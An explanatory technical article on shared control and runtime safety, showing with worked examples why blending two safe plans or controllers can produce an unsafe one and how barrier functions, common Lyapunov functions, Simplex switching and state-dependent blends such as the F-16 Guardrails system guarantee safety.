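# Why blending two safe plans can produce an unsafe one in AI oversight

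## What it means to blend two plans

In the control of robots and other automatic systems, blending means merging the commands of two decision-makers, usually a person and a machine, into one. A wheelchair user pushes a joystick, a program works out a path around the furniture, and the motors receive a mixture of the two commands. Engineers call this shared control, a term that Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, in *Shared Control/Autonomy*, trace to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. Both decision-makers can also be programs, such as a learned controller and a safety mechanism that steps in when the controller errs.

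In cluttered surroundings, a blended command can be unsafe even when the person's command and the machine's command are each free of collisions, as Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) note in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*.

### The basic terms

A policy is a rule that chooses each action using new observations. A plan is a sequence of actions, such as "two metres forward, turn left, go through the door", that belong together and are fixed in advance.

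An override lets a person or program replace what the policy would do. Switching, or takeover, gives full control to one source at a time. A partial override replaces only some of the controls, steps or running time, and leaves the rest to the policy.

A blend is a weighted average of two actions. If one source proposes action a and the other proposes action b, the machine carries out

u = w·a + (1−w)·b,

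where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, call the question of how to combine the two sources "arbitration". They concluded from a user study that the answer should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in its user. Practice is often cruder. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) describes a robot that gives operator and machine equal weight at all times, a value its builders chose heuristically. Guler and colleagues let the machine's weight fall as the gap between the two commands grows.

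Oversight of an AI system, in the broad sense, is everything people and their tools do to prevent, notice and correct its failures. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call this "supervision" and divide it into control and a narrower kind of oversight. Control acts before or during operation to prevent failures, while oversight in the narrower sense sets policy or reviews what has already happened.

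### One obstacle, two safe plans

A robot, treated here as a point, drives down a wide corridor towards an obstacle. Its sideways position is its distance in metres from the centre line, positive to the right. The obstacle covers the positions from −1 to 1. Plan A passes it at +2 and plan B at −2, so either plan on its own clears it by a metre.

Now blend the two, with weight w on plan A. The robot passes at

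2w + (−2)(1−w) = 4w − 2.

The robot collides whenever that number lies between −1 and 1, which happens for every w between 0.25 and 0.75. Half of all possible weights cause a crash, and equal weighting drives the robot into the centre of the obstacle. The other blends miss the obstacle but leave less room. At w = 0.8, the robot passes at 1.2 and clears the obstacle by 20 centimetres, while plan A alone would leave a metre.

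More cautious plans, which pass farther from the obstacle, narrow the range of weights that cause a collision. Suppose the two plans pass at +d and −d, and the obstacle extends a distance r to each side. The robot then collides when w is within r/(2d) of 0.5. If r is 1 metre, the weights that cause a collision range from 0.45 to 0.55 when the plans pass at 10 metres, and from roughly 0.05 to 0.95 when they pass at 1.1 metres. But w = 0.5 causes a collision at every distance, so more cautious plans don't help in this example if the designer fixes the weight at one half.

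Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, drew a similar scene and spelled out the dilemma it poses. With nearly equal weights the blend is unsafe. A heavy weight on the machine overrides a person whose choice was perfectly safe, and a heavy weight on the person leaves that person without assistance. (Trautman also proved a general result about linear blending when either side has distinct options, meaning separate good choices with bad ones between them.)

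Blending is safe if both plans pass the obstacle on the same side. With plans at +2 and +3, every blend lies between 2 and 3 and clears the obstacle. The problem arises when unsafe plans lie between two safe ones, a condition mathematicians make precise using convexity.

### Four ways of combining

Researchers use "mixing", "blending" and "sharing" for at least four different procedures, and the procedures give different results at the same obstacle.

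**Averaging actions** is the procedure just described. The machine carries out a compromise that neither source proposed.

**Choosing one plan at random and keeping it** is much safer than it sounds. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) defines this as a lottery at the start of an episode that picks one of two policies, with probabilities ρ and 1−ρ, and the learner plays that policy for the entire episode. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) uses the same construction. At the obstacle, the robot passes at +2 or at −2 and never crashes. This is easy to confuse with averaging because, if plan A is picked with probability w, the mean position over many runs is again 4w − 2, though no single run passes at that position.

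If plan A causes harm with probability p and plan B with probability q, the lottery causes harm with probability wp + (1−w)q, which is at most the larger of p and q. But this guarantee applies only to the lottery as a whole. In the 2023 work, the policy drawn for a particular episode may still fall below the required level of performance.

**Alternating over time** means switching between the plans during the run. Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) call this a "step-mixture" in *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies*, to distinguish it from the one-off lottery. The system picks a policy again after each step or every few steps. Suppose the robot starts on the centre line with four steps left before the obstacle, and each step moves it half a metre sideways, to the right under plan A and to the left under plan B. Strict alternation returns it to the centre line and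 into the obstacle. If a fair coin decides each step, the robot gets clear only when all four tosses agree, which happens in 2 of the 16 possible sequences. It therefore crashes with probability 87.5%, even though it never carries out an averaged command.

That calculation treats A and B as plans, whose steps don't change in response to the other source's moves. If A and B were instead policies that each steered towards the nearer side of the obstacle, they would agree from the second step onwards, and the robot would get past. Whether alternating between two sources is dangerous therefore depends a good deal on how they respond to each other.

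Many partial overrides **take some controls or steps from each plan**. Hagenow and colleagues call the version that splits the controls "divisible control". Typically, a person moves a robot arm while software points the camera. Suppose plan A still swerves to the right at full speed, but plan B now stays on the centre line and brakes to a halt before the obstacle. Both plans are safe, but a blend that takes its steering from plan B and its speed from plan A drives the robot into the obstacle at full speed. The opposite split, which swerves and brakes, does no harm in this example. Splitting by steps can also fail. Two half-metre steps to the right from one plan, followed by two to the left from another, put the robot back on the centre line.

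Robotics researchers have studied averaging more than the other procedures. Hagenow and colleagues surveyed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024, of which 32 blended inputs, 12 had the person and robot take turns, and 10 divided the controls between them.

A method's name does not reliably show which procedure a system uses. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) describes its method as blending, but the method averages the probabilities of commands rather than the commands themselves, because "up" and "right" have no average that is itself a definite command. If the person's strategy and the machine's strategy each assign a probability to every command, the blended strategy assigns each command the weighted average of those two probabilities. The robot then carries out one definite command at each step, which amounts to alternating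 between the two strategies at random.

Cubuktepe and colleagues also treat switching as a special case of blending in which the weight is always 0 or 1, as does Trautman in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*. This is correct at any single instant, but it can mislead over a whole drive, because the robot that alternates strictly between plans A and B ends up exactly where equal averaging would have put it.

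### Three things that can be safe

The word "safe" needs as careful a definition as "blend", because people use it to describe single actions, whole plans and policies.

A safe action should leave the system in the safe set, the states from which harm is still avoidable. Checking only that the action causes no immediate harm is too weak a test. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), robot navigation most commonly uses a test of this kind, which counts a robot as safe if its body does not overlap an obstacle. But a fast robot may have touched nothing yet and still have no manoeuvre left that avoids a crash, which roboticists call an inevitable collision state.

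A plan is safe if carrying it out in full from a given starting point causes no harm. Carrying out only half of a safe plan may still cause harm.

A policy is safe if it avoids harm for as long as it keeps control. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI agents built on language models. It defines the safe set as the states from which some policy avoids failure at every later time. Failure might be a car crash or, for a shopping agent, a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living. An agent in the safe set can still fail if its controller doesn't follow a policy that keeps it safe.

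An action can be safe only because of what the controller that chose it will do next. Suppose a car is approaching a barrier at 20 metres per second. A braking controller can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop, and it starts braking 45 metres from the barrier. A steering controller never brakes. It drives straight until the barrier is 25 metres away and then swerves around it, which we assume is enough room. Each controller is safe if it drives the whole way.

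Suppose the steering controller drives until 30 metres remain, and an override then hands the car to the braking controller. The braking controller applies full force at once, but the car still hits the barrier at 10 metres per second. The car was in the safe set until the handover because it could still have swerved to avoid the barrier. Driving straight to that point was safe only if a swerve followed, and the braking controller does not swerve.

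Published safety proofs can rest on the same kind of promise. *Priority-based intersection management with kinodynamic constraints* (2013) proves that its motion planner avoids collisions by showing that, at every time step, the vehicles could still brake without hitting anything. The proof assumes that the planner keeps control of the brakes, so it no longer applies if another controller takes over.

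An override that only blocks actions can also produce an unsafe plan, because blocking one action in a plan leaves the system with a different plan. Pandya and colleagues point out that when a car is heading for an obstacle at high speed, an AI agent that refuses to steer can cause the accident.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

Two claims about combinations are easy to run together. Write R for the probability of harm. The strong claim is that a combination can be worse than both of its ingredients:

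R(combination) > max(R(A), R(B)).

The weak claim is that it can be worse than the better ingredient:

R(combination) > min(R(A), R(B)).

The strong claim is the one that matters for blending safe plans. The obstacle example is the most extreme case of it, because neither plan carries any risk but an equal blend of the two is certain to crash.

A small example from Cubuktepe and colleagues satisfies only the weak claim. An agent makes two choices in a row. Each time, one option carries a 0.6 chance of moving closer to a bad state, and the other carries a 0.4 chance. A strategy that always takes the riskier option reaches the bad state with probability 0.36, and one that always takes the safer option does so with probability 0.16. If the agent picks between the options with equal odds at each step, the figure is 0.25. That breaks the example's limit of 0.21, which the safer strategy meets,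 but it is still well below 0.36. (A single coin toss at the start, kept to throughout, would give 0.26.)

Blending a careful driver's plan with a careless driver's may well produce a plan whose risk is somewhere between the two. A designer who knows the risk will fall in between can test the two plans separately and treat the worse result as an upper limit on the risk. The strong claim, that two safe plans can produce an unsafe one, removes that limit. A learned policy and an override may each pass their own tests, and the combination may still fail in a way that neither set of tests could have revealed.

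A blend of two plans can be riskier than the safer plan (the weak claim) or riskier than both (the strong claim). If both plans are perfectly safe, the claims are equivalent, because a blend with any risk is riskier than either plan. The claims differ when the plans carry different risks, as a learned policy and its override usually do. Evidence for the strong claim must then include the risk of each plan alone and the risk of the blend. Comparing the blend with only the safer plan establishes just the weak claim.

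In some settings, the outcome described by the strong claim provably cannot occur. *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* considers decision problems in which every policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states. In these problems, an agent can, at each visit to a state, pick at random among the actions that optimal policies would take there and still earn the best possible long-run average reward. The requirement of a single recurring set is demanding, and it excludes any problem with an unrecoverable crash that some policy can avoid forever.

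## When the average of two safe actions is safe

A designer can often tell whether blending is safe before building anything by looking at the set of actions that are safe in a given state. If that set is convex, meaning it contains every point on the line segment between any two of its points, then every blend of two safe actions is safe, because the blend w·a + (1−w)·b lies on the segment between a and b. Blends of three or more safe actions are also safe, since a designer can build them up two at a time.

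If the set of safe actions isn't convex, at least one pair of safe actions has an unsafe blend, as in the corridor example, where the two actions pass the obstacle on opposite sides. A designer who blends anyway must separately guarantee that the two sources never choose such a pair.

The convexity test applies to actions, but people can easily apply it to states by mistake. In a room with a pillar, the places where a robot can safely stand do not form a convex set, because a straight line between two of them can pass through the pillar. The safe velocities at any one of those places may still form a convex set.

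### One barrier function permits a half-space of actions

The main positive result covers systems of the form

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, x′ is its rate of change and u is the action. f gives the rate of change when the action is zero, and g gives how strongly each part of the action affects that rate. The action has to enter linearly, so a term like the cosine of u isn't allowed.

Now take a barrier function h, a smooth function of the state that is non-negative on the safe set. The usual condition on the action is

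h′ ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it forbids any further shrinking. A system that starts in the safe set and always obeys the condition therefore stays there.

By the chain rule, h′ = ∇h·f + (∇h·g)u, where ∇h is the gradient of h. Write p for ∇h·f + α(h) and q for ∇h·g. The condition becomes

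p + q·u ≥ 0.

In any given state, p and q are fixed, so this is a single linear inequality in u. The actions that satisfy it lie on one side of a straight line (or of a plane, if the action has three components). Mathematicians call such a region a half-space, and half-spaces are convex. If a and b both satisfy the inequality, then

p + q·(w·a + (1−w)·b) = w(p + q·a) + (1−w)(p + q·b) ≥ 0,

because neither term on the right is negative. *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (2023) writes the set of safe inputs as the same linear inequality. Any controller that stays inside that set keeps the system safe, provided its commands vary smoothly enough with the state (the technical requirement is Lipschitz continuity). The weight may therefore change from moment to moment, so long as it doesn't jump.

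For example, suppose a robot can choose its velocity freely and is heading for a round obstacle. Let h be the distance from the robot to the obstacle's edge, and let α(h) = 0.5h, so the robot may close at most half the remaining distance per second. With 2 metres left, it may approach at up to 1 metre per second, with no limit on its sideways speed.

Source A proposes 1 metre per second to the right and 0.9 forward. Source B proposes 1 to the left and 0.7 forward. The value of p + q·u is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for A and 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 for B, so both actions satisfy the inequality. An equal blend cancels the sideways motion and drives the robot straight at the obstacle at 0.8 metres per second. The value for the blend is 0.2, which also satisfies the inequality.

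This case resembles the crash in the corridor, but here the robot never touches the obstacle. With 0.4 metres left, the speed limit is 0.2 metres per second. Both sources must stay within it, so every blend of them does too. Even at the fastest permitted approach, the robot still has more than a centimetre left after ten seconds. A barrier function guarantees that the robot avoids harm but doesn't ensure that it makes progress, and in this case the robot gets stuck in front of the obstacle.

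The corridor plans lacked this protection because nobody checked their later steps against the states the blend would lead to. Here, both sources must satisfy the condition wherever the robot actually is.

Because actions must enter linearly, whether a blend is safe can depend on which quantity is averaged. Suppose the robot always travels at 1 metre per second and the two sources choose only its heading. One metre from the obstacle, the condition limits the approach speed to 0.5 metres per second. Headings of 70 degrees to the right and 70 degrees to the left each give an approach speed of about 0.34 metres per second, so both are permitted. Their average is straight ahead at 1 metre per second, twice the limit. With the same obstacle and barrier function, a robot that could vary its speed and averaged the two velocities instead would move straight ahead at about 0.34 metres per second,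 which is within the limit.

### Two certificates can each be right and their blend wrong

The derivation assumes that both actions satisfy the same inequality. If each controller has its own barrier function, there are two half-spaces, and a blend of an action from one half-space with an action from the other may lie in neither.

Suppose a robot rolls forward at a fixed 1 metre per second and can move sideways at up to 1 metre per second in either direction. The obstacle again covers sideways positions from −1 to 1. Let s be the robot's sideways position, D its distance from the obstacle and u its sideways speed, positive to the right. Before it arrives, the robot can shift sideways by at most D metres, so it can still pass on the right as long as

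h_R = s + D − 1 ≥ 0,

and it can still pass on the left as long as

h_L = −s + D − 1 ≥ 0.

Both are valid barrier functions, and the robot can satisfy either one all the way to the obstacle despite its limited sideways speed. If α(h) = h and the robot is on the centre line, the first permits sideways speeds of at least 2 − D, and the second permits speeds of at most D − 2.

Three metres from the obstacle, both barrier functions permit every sideways speed the robot can reach, so any blend is safe. At two metres, the first permits only zero or rightward speeds, and the second only zero or leftward speeds. At one and a half metres, a robot passing on the right must move right at 0.5 metres per second or faster, and one passing on the left must move left at least that fast. If one source proposes 0.6 to the right and the other 0.6 to the left, each proposal has a sound proof of safety, but neither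 proof covers their average, which is zero. A robot that keeps going straight can no longer pass on either side once it comes within a metre of the obstacle.

The natural way to merge the two functions into one is to take their maximum, since the robot is safe while at least one of them is non-negative. This does not repair the argument, because the maximum has a kink on the centre line, where the robot's options divide, and so lacks the single gradient that the derivation requires there.

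Keeping the smaller function non-negative, by contrast, means respecting both limits at once. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) combines limits this way for a modified F-16 fighter jet that had to stay above an altitude floor and inside a permitted airspace. Each smooth limit restricts the safe actions to a half-space, and the overlap of any number of half-spaces is convex, so if the actions from both sources satisfy every limit, their blend does too.

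The average of two actions is guaranteed to be safe only if each action satisfies every limit. Suppose a robot near the corner of a room may move east at no more than 1 metre per second and north at no more than 1. Source A, checked only against the east limit, proposes 0.5 east and 3 north. Source B, checked only against the north limit, proposes 3 east and 0.5 north. Their average is 1.75 in both directions, which breaks both limits, although each proposal broke only one.

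### Actuator limits are a different matter

Motors, brakes and steering gear have limits, and the commands within those limits usually form a convex set. If a wheel can turn 30 degrees either way, it can also turn to the average of any two angles in that range. But being achievable is almost no evidence that the average is safe. In the example above, a sideways speed of zero is in the middle of the robot's range, and commanding it causes the crash.

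Two papers on blended controllers separate the question of whether a blended command stays within actuator limits from the question of whether it is safe. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) treats the first as trivial and proves safety by a separate argument, in which all the weight shifts to a backup controller at the edge of the safe set. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses convexity to show that a blended command is valid, and relies on a similar shift of weight for safety.

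The experiments by Cao and colleagues also show what can happen without that shift. One method they tested averages a learned policy with a safe controller, using a weight that the system adjusts only to improve task performance. On a simulated quadrotor, this blend had about 47,000 safety violations on average, against about 2,400 for a learned policy with no protection. The results varied so much over the five runs that the standard deviation was larger than the average. On the other three tasks, the blend had fewer violations than the unprotected policy, and it had none on a blood glucose control task. These results are good evidence that averaging with a safe controller does not by itself make a system safe. The comparison isn't clean evidence for the strong claim, because the policy inside the blend learned under different conditions from the one that ran alone.

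Actuator limits can, however, invalidate the barrier function. With unlimited actuators, some action satisfies the linear inequality as long as the action affects h. *Pareto Control Barrier Function for Inner Safe Set Maximization Under Input Constraints* (2024) points out that with real actuators, the machine may be unable to perform any action that satisfies it. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives an example of an unstable system in which every available input eventually leads out of the supposed safe set. In such cases the set of permitted actions is empty, so it is convex only in a trivial sense.

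For example, the braking car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If h is just the distance to the barrier, h is still positive when the car is 30 metres away at that speed, even though braking can no longer prevent a crash. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) therefore calls the region where a designer wants the system to stay the "constraint set", and warns that it is not necessarily a safe set.

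For a car that can only brake, the fix is to subtract the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/10,

where d is the distance to the barrier in metres and v is the speed in metres per second. At 45 metres and 20 metres per second, h is 5. With α(h) = h, the condition then requires the car to brake at 3.75 metres per second squared or harder, and the brakes can deliver up to 5. If one source brakes at 4 and the other at 5, every blend brakes at between 4 and 5 and is safe. At 40 metres only full braking will do, and both sources must ask for it.

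### Two stable controllers with an unstable average

Some systems have no obstacle to avoid but must return to a resting state after a disturbance, as a drone must return to a hover. Two controllers may each manage this but fail when averaged.

Let the state consist of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which measure how far the system is from rest. The controllers set their rates of change directly, so this is about the simplest system possible. Controller A sets

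x₁′ = −x₁ + 4x₂ and x₂′ = −x₂,

and controller B sets

x₁′ = −x₁ and x₂′ = 4x₁ − x₂.

In matrix form, these are [[−1,4],[0,−1]] and [[−1,0],[4,−1]]. An engineer checks whether such a system settles by computing the eigenvalues of its matrix, which give the rates at which the system grows or shrinks along particular directions. The system comes to rest if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. Both eigenvalues of each matrix are −1, so both controllers pass.

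The system starts at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Under controller A, x₂ decays from the start, while x₁ follows (1 + 4t)e^(−t). It rises to about 1.9 at 0.75 seconds, then falls to 0.14 by five seconds. Under controller B, x₁ and x₂ swap roles.

An equal blend has the matrix [[−1,2],[2,−1]], whose eigenvalues are 1 and −3. The positive eigenvalue belongs to the direction x₁ = x₂, where the system starts, so both numbers grow as e^t. They pass 20 after three seconds and are near 150 after five. If harm occurs when either number reaches 10, both controllers avoid it from this starting point, but the blend reaches 10 in 2.3 seconds, which again illustrates the strong claim.

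The blend is unstable because it creates a feedback loop that neither controller has alone. Under controller A, x₂ raises x₁, but nothing raises x₂, so a disturbance dies out. Under controller B, only the reverse happens: x₁ raises x₂. The blend includes both effects at half strength, which is still enough for x₁ and x₂ to raise each other faster than they decay.

Using unequal weights doesn't help much. With weight w on controller A, the eigenvalues are −1 ± 4√(w(1−w)), and one is positive for every w between about 0.07 and 0.93, so the system is unstable even with 90% of the weight on one controller. Rapidly alternating between the controllers can also destabilise the system because, as *Stability of Planar Switched Systems* notes, stability under arbitrary switching depends only on the set of possible averages.

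### How a shared Lyapunov function rules this out

A Lyapunov function is an energy-like quantity V that is zero at rest, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing while the controller is running. Every controller that reliably brings its system to rest has one. The problem in the example is that the two controllers have different Lyapunov functions.

For controller A, V = x₁² + 5x₂² works. In the state (1, 1), V is 6, and controller A reduces it at a rate of 4 per second, but controller B increases it by 28 per second. An equal blend therefore increases V by 12 per second, the average of −4 and 28.

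Now suppose that both controllers share a Lyapunov function, a function V that decreases under each of them. The rate of change of V is linear in x′, so under a blend it is the weighted average of the two controllers' rates. Both rates are negative, so V decreases under every blend. This is the same argument as for the half-space, and it also holds if the weight varies over time. If every harmful state has V greater than some number c, then h = c − V is a barrier function. Because h never decreases, the system can't reach a harmful state from a state where V is below c.

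For linear controllers like these, a designer can search for V by computer. Write V as xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive away from rest. The requirement on the controllers' matrices A₁ and A₂ is that

A₁ᵀP + PA₁ and A₂ᵀP + PA₂

are both negative definite, which in plain terms means that V falls in every direction under each of them. *Stability of Fractional Order Switching Systems* (2012) quotes the theorem, from Boyd and colleagues in 1994, that a single P of this kind covers every weighted average of the matrices. Efficient numerical methods exist for finding P, according to Liberzon (2023), in *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems*.

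Two checks can make it unnecessary to search for a common Lyapunov function. *On the asymptotic hyperstability of switched systems* (2013) lists the stability of every weighted average as a necessary condition for such a function. So if the equal blend has a positive eigenvalue, as it does here, there is no point in looking for P. Liberzon describes a proof that a common Lyapunov function always exists when the matrices are stable and commute, meaning that A₁A₂ = A₂A₁. For example, two controllers that push every part of the state straight back towards rest, one three times as hard as the other, meet this condition.

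Blending can be safe even when a search for a shared function of the form xᵀPx fails. In a university lecture, Peet gives the pair [[−1,−1],[1,−1]] and [[−1,−10],[0.1,−1]], which have no such function but remain stable under any pattern of switching between them. Their blends are also stable, because the eigenvalues of every weighted average have a real part of −1. A designer can look for a more complicated V, though Liberzon warns that there is no systematic method for constructing one in general.

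### Systems that act in steps

The argument so far assumes that the state changes continuously. Software often acts in discrete steps, and then a shared Lyapunov function is no longer enough. *SOS-Convex Lyapunov Functions and Stability of Difference Inclusions* (Ahmadi and Jungers, 2018) gives a counterexample. One rule replaces the state (x₁, x₂) with (x₁x₂, 0), and the other replaces it with (0, x₁x₂). From (3, 3), the first rule leads to (9, 0) and then to (0, 0). The second rule also reaches (0, 0) in two steps, as does any alternation between the two, because the first step sets one of the numbers to zero and the next product is therefore zero.

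The average of the two rules replaces both numbers with half their product. From (3, 3), the state goes to (4.5, 4.5), then to about (10, 10), then past (51, 51), and keeps growing. Averaging is the only dangerous way to combine these two rules, and it is dangerous only from some starting points. From (1, 1), for example, the state shrinks towards zero.

The two rules do share a Lyapunov function, V = x₁²x₂² + x₁² + x₂². At (3, 3) it equals 99, and either rule reduces it to 81, but at the average of the two resulting states it is about 451. The continuous-time argument fails because V can be much larger at the average of two states than at either one.

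Ahmadi and Jungers prove that the guarantee holds again if V is convex. A convex function's value at a blend of two points is never larger than the weighted average of its values at those points, so if both rules reduce V, any blend of them does too. For the two rules above, the convex function x₁² + x₂² works as V as long as x₁ and x₂ are both between −1 and 1, which is consistent with (1, 1) being a safe start.

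### A checklist before blending

- **Same certificate.** Both sources should satisfy the same barrier function or reduce the same Lyapunov function, and if there are several limits, both sources should meet all of them. Two separate proofs of safety are not enough. In a system that acts in steps, the shared Lyapunov function should also be convex.

- **Same state estimate.** Both proposals need checking against one estimate of the current state. Suppose the robot facing the round obstacle is 2 metres away and may approach at 1 metre per second, but source B works from an old reading of 4 metres and proposes 2. If source A proposes 1, the equal blend is 1.5, which is over the limit. If the true state is uncertain, the designer can require each action to satisfy the condition for every state within the margin of error. The permitted set is then an overlap of half-spaces, which is still convex.

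- **Convex set of safe actions.** The designer should check this for the quantity that the system actually averages, such as velocity or heading, and confirm that the actuators can deliver at least one permitted action in every state the system may reach. An average that stays within actuator limits does not pass this test.

- **Small delay.** The system must carry out the blend before the state has changed much. The car 45 metres from the barrier has 5 metres to spare, and at 20 metres per second it uses them up in a quarter of a second. Slow actuators have a similar effect. On the F-16, Singletary and colleagues kept the commanded g-force within its limits at all times, but the force measured on board overshot them by fractions of a g, because the real actuators behaved less simply than the model. They suggest a wider margin on the command or a more detailed model as remedies.

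## Combining a learned policy with an automatic override

A learned policy rarely comes with a barrier function or a Lyapunov function, so a designer usually can't show that the policy and its override satisfy the same condition. Engineers have three main designs that don't need such a proof, because they rely on a guarantee about the override and assume nothing about the policy.

### Three designs for one braking car

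This example again uses the car heading for a barrier at 20 metres per second. The learned policy holds that speed, while the backup controller brakes at full force. The margin is still h = d − v²/10, the distance to spare if the backup controller started braking now.

**Switching** is the oldest design. The computer scientist Lui Sha described it in 2001 as the Simplex architecture. It has a learned policy, a backup controller and a decision module that chooses between them. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe a version that repeats these steps many times a second:

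1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the state to which that action would lead.
3. The module checks whether the backup controller can provably recover from that state.
4. If it can, the system carries out the policy's action. If not, the backup controller takes over completely.
5. The backup controller hands control back once the system is well inside the region where it is stable.

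If the module checks 20 times a second, the car travels one metre between checks. The backup controller therefore takes over with between 40 and 41 metres left, just before it could no longer stop in time. Simplex would have prevented the failed handover at 30 metres, because it tests what this particular backup controller can do.

**An optimizing safety filter** makes the smallest permitted change. At each step, it looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies the barrier condition and stays within the actuator limits. "Closest" usually means the smallest squared difference, which makes the search a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem. With α(h) = h, the barrier condition for the car is

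braking ≥ 5(1 − h/v).

If the policy already brakes at least this hard, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, the filter applies exactly the required amount.

**A state-dependent blend** averages the two actions, with a weight that depends on the margin:

u = w·(backup action) + (1−w)·(policy action), where w = e^(−βh).

The weight on the backup controller is close to 0 when the margin is large and reaches 1 when the margin is zero. A larger β delays the change until the car is closer to danger. With β = 0.1 per metre, the three designs brake as follows when the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (in metres per second squared):

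| Distance to the barrier | Switching | Optimizing filter | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 50 m | 0 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 45 m | 0 | 3.75 | 3.0 |
| 40 m | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All three reach full braking at 40 metres. A blend with a fixed weight of one half brakes at 2.5 throughout and never reaches full braking. If it starts 60 metres away, the car hits the barrier at 10 metres per second.

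### Switching on a real robot

Jäger and colleagues tested Simplex on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its planned path. Computing the backup controller's recovery region in advance took about 100 minutes for each set of controller settings. While the robot was driving, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of the 50 milliseconds available.

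The guarantee depended heavily on the model of the robot. In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, the team reversed the steering command for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs. With the module predicting one step ahead, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path. With the same one-step prediction, the physical robot strayed 5 to 11 metres. The model left out effects such as wheel slip and slow actuators, so the backup controller needed more room than the proof allowed. Predicting 15 steps ahead, or three quarters of a second, kept the robot within 0.7 metres of the path in every physical run.

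These tests also produced some real-world evidence for the strong claim that a combination can be worse than either of its parts. Jäger and colleagues used two backup controllers, one slower with a wide recovery region and one faster with a narrower region. With prediction 10 steps ahead, the robot stayed within its limit in all 86 interventions where either controller was used alone. When the system could switch between them during a recovery, the robot broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, by up to 11 centimetres. If breaches were equally likely in all 129 interventions, all three would fall among the interventions that allowed switching about 3.5% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

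The team then used Simplex to supervise a neural network that had learned to drive by imitating a person. In three runs on an urban track, with a 12-step prediction horizon, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path. The backup controller intervened about once per run, for at most about a second.

### Why the F-16 blend is provably safe

Singletary and colleagues built Guardrails, their system for the F-16, around a state-dependent blend. An aircraft has no margin formula as simple as d − v²/10, so Guardrails calculates the margin by simulating the backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the current state. The margin is the smaller of two numbers. The first is the smallest clearance from any limit during the turn. The second shows whether the turn ends in a state where the backup controller can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. If neither number is negative, the backup controller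 can still save the aircraft.

The proof has three steps:

1. The backup controller never takes the aircraft out of the set of states with a non-negative margin. If the whole turn is safe from the current state, the rest of it is safe from every later state on the same path.
2. At the boundary of this set, the margin is zero, so w = e⁰ = 1. The blended command there is exactly the backup controller's command.
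3. The aircraft can leave the set only by crossing the boundary. At the boundary it moves just as it would under the backup controller, which does not take it across.

The proof also requires the weight and both sources' commands to vary smoothly enough with the state, in the same technical sense as for barrier functions. It does not show that the average is harmless. Inside the boundary, the blend could be a worse action than either source proposed, and the proof would still hold because the backup controller has full control before the aircraft can leave the set. The proof would also hold for any other smooth rule that gave the backup controller full control at the boundary.

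The car shows the same thing in one line. When the policy doesn't brake, the margin changes at the rate

h′ = −v(1 − w).

As h approaches zero, w approaches 1 and the margin stops shrinking. If w is instead fixed at one half, the margin keeps shrinking at half the car's speed and soon becomes negative.

The proof assumes that the weight changes continuously, but a digital controller updates it in steps. Suppose β is 2 per metre and the car has 0.3 metres of margin left at 20 metres per second. The weight is 0.55, so the car brakes at 2.7 metres per second squared. Over the next twentieth of a second it loses 0.45 metres of margin and crosses the boundary before the weight can reach 1. Even with full braking from then on, the car hits the barrier at about 1.2 metres per second. With β = 0.1, it would lose only about a tenth of its remaining margin in each step. A larger β leaves the policy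 in control for longer but requires faster updates or extra margin.

### The flight tests

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on their F-16, the X-62 VISTA, in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot stood in for the untrusted policy and tried to break the limits. The team reported success on all 14 test points.

In the altitude test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot pushed toward the upper limit and then the lower one, and the aircraft stayed within both. The weight on the backup controller never quite reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. When the pilot turned away from a limit, the weight quickly fell.

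In another test, the pilot flew at the edge of a permitted airspace and then tried for about 25 seconds to roll the aircraft across it. Guardrails took almost complete control and kept the aircraft parallel to the edge. The hardest tests combined the airspace edge, an altitude floor and a limit on g-force. In one of them, the pilot tried repeatedly over ten minutes but never crossed the edge or the floor. There were small overshoots in g-force, but Guardrails enforced that limit by clipping the command rather than by blending, so they are not evidence against the blend.

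The flights show that a state-dependent blend can work on a full-sized aircraft against someone trying to defeat it. They don't show that it is safer than switching or an optimizing filter, because the team flew neither for comparison. The proof assumes the aircraft is a point mass flying without wind, and fourteen tests can't cover everything that model leaves out.

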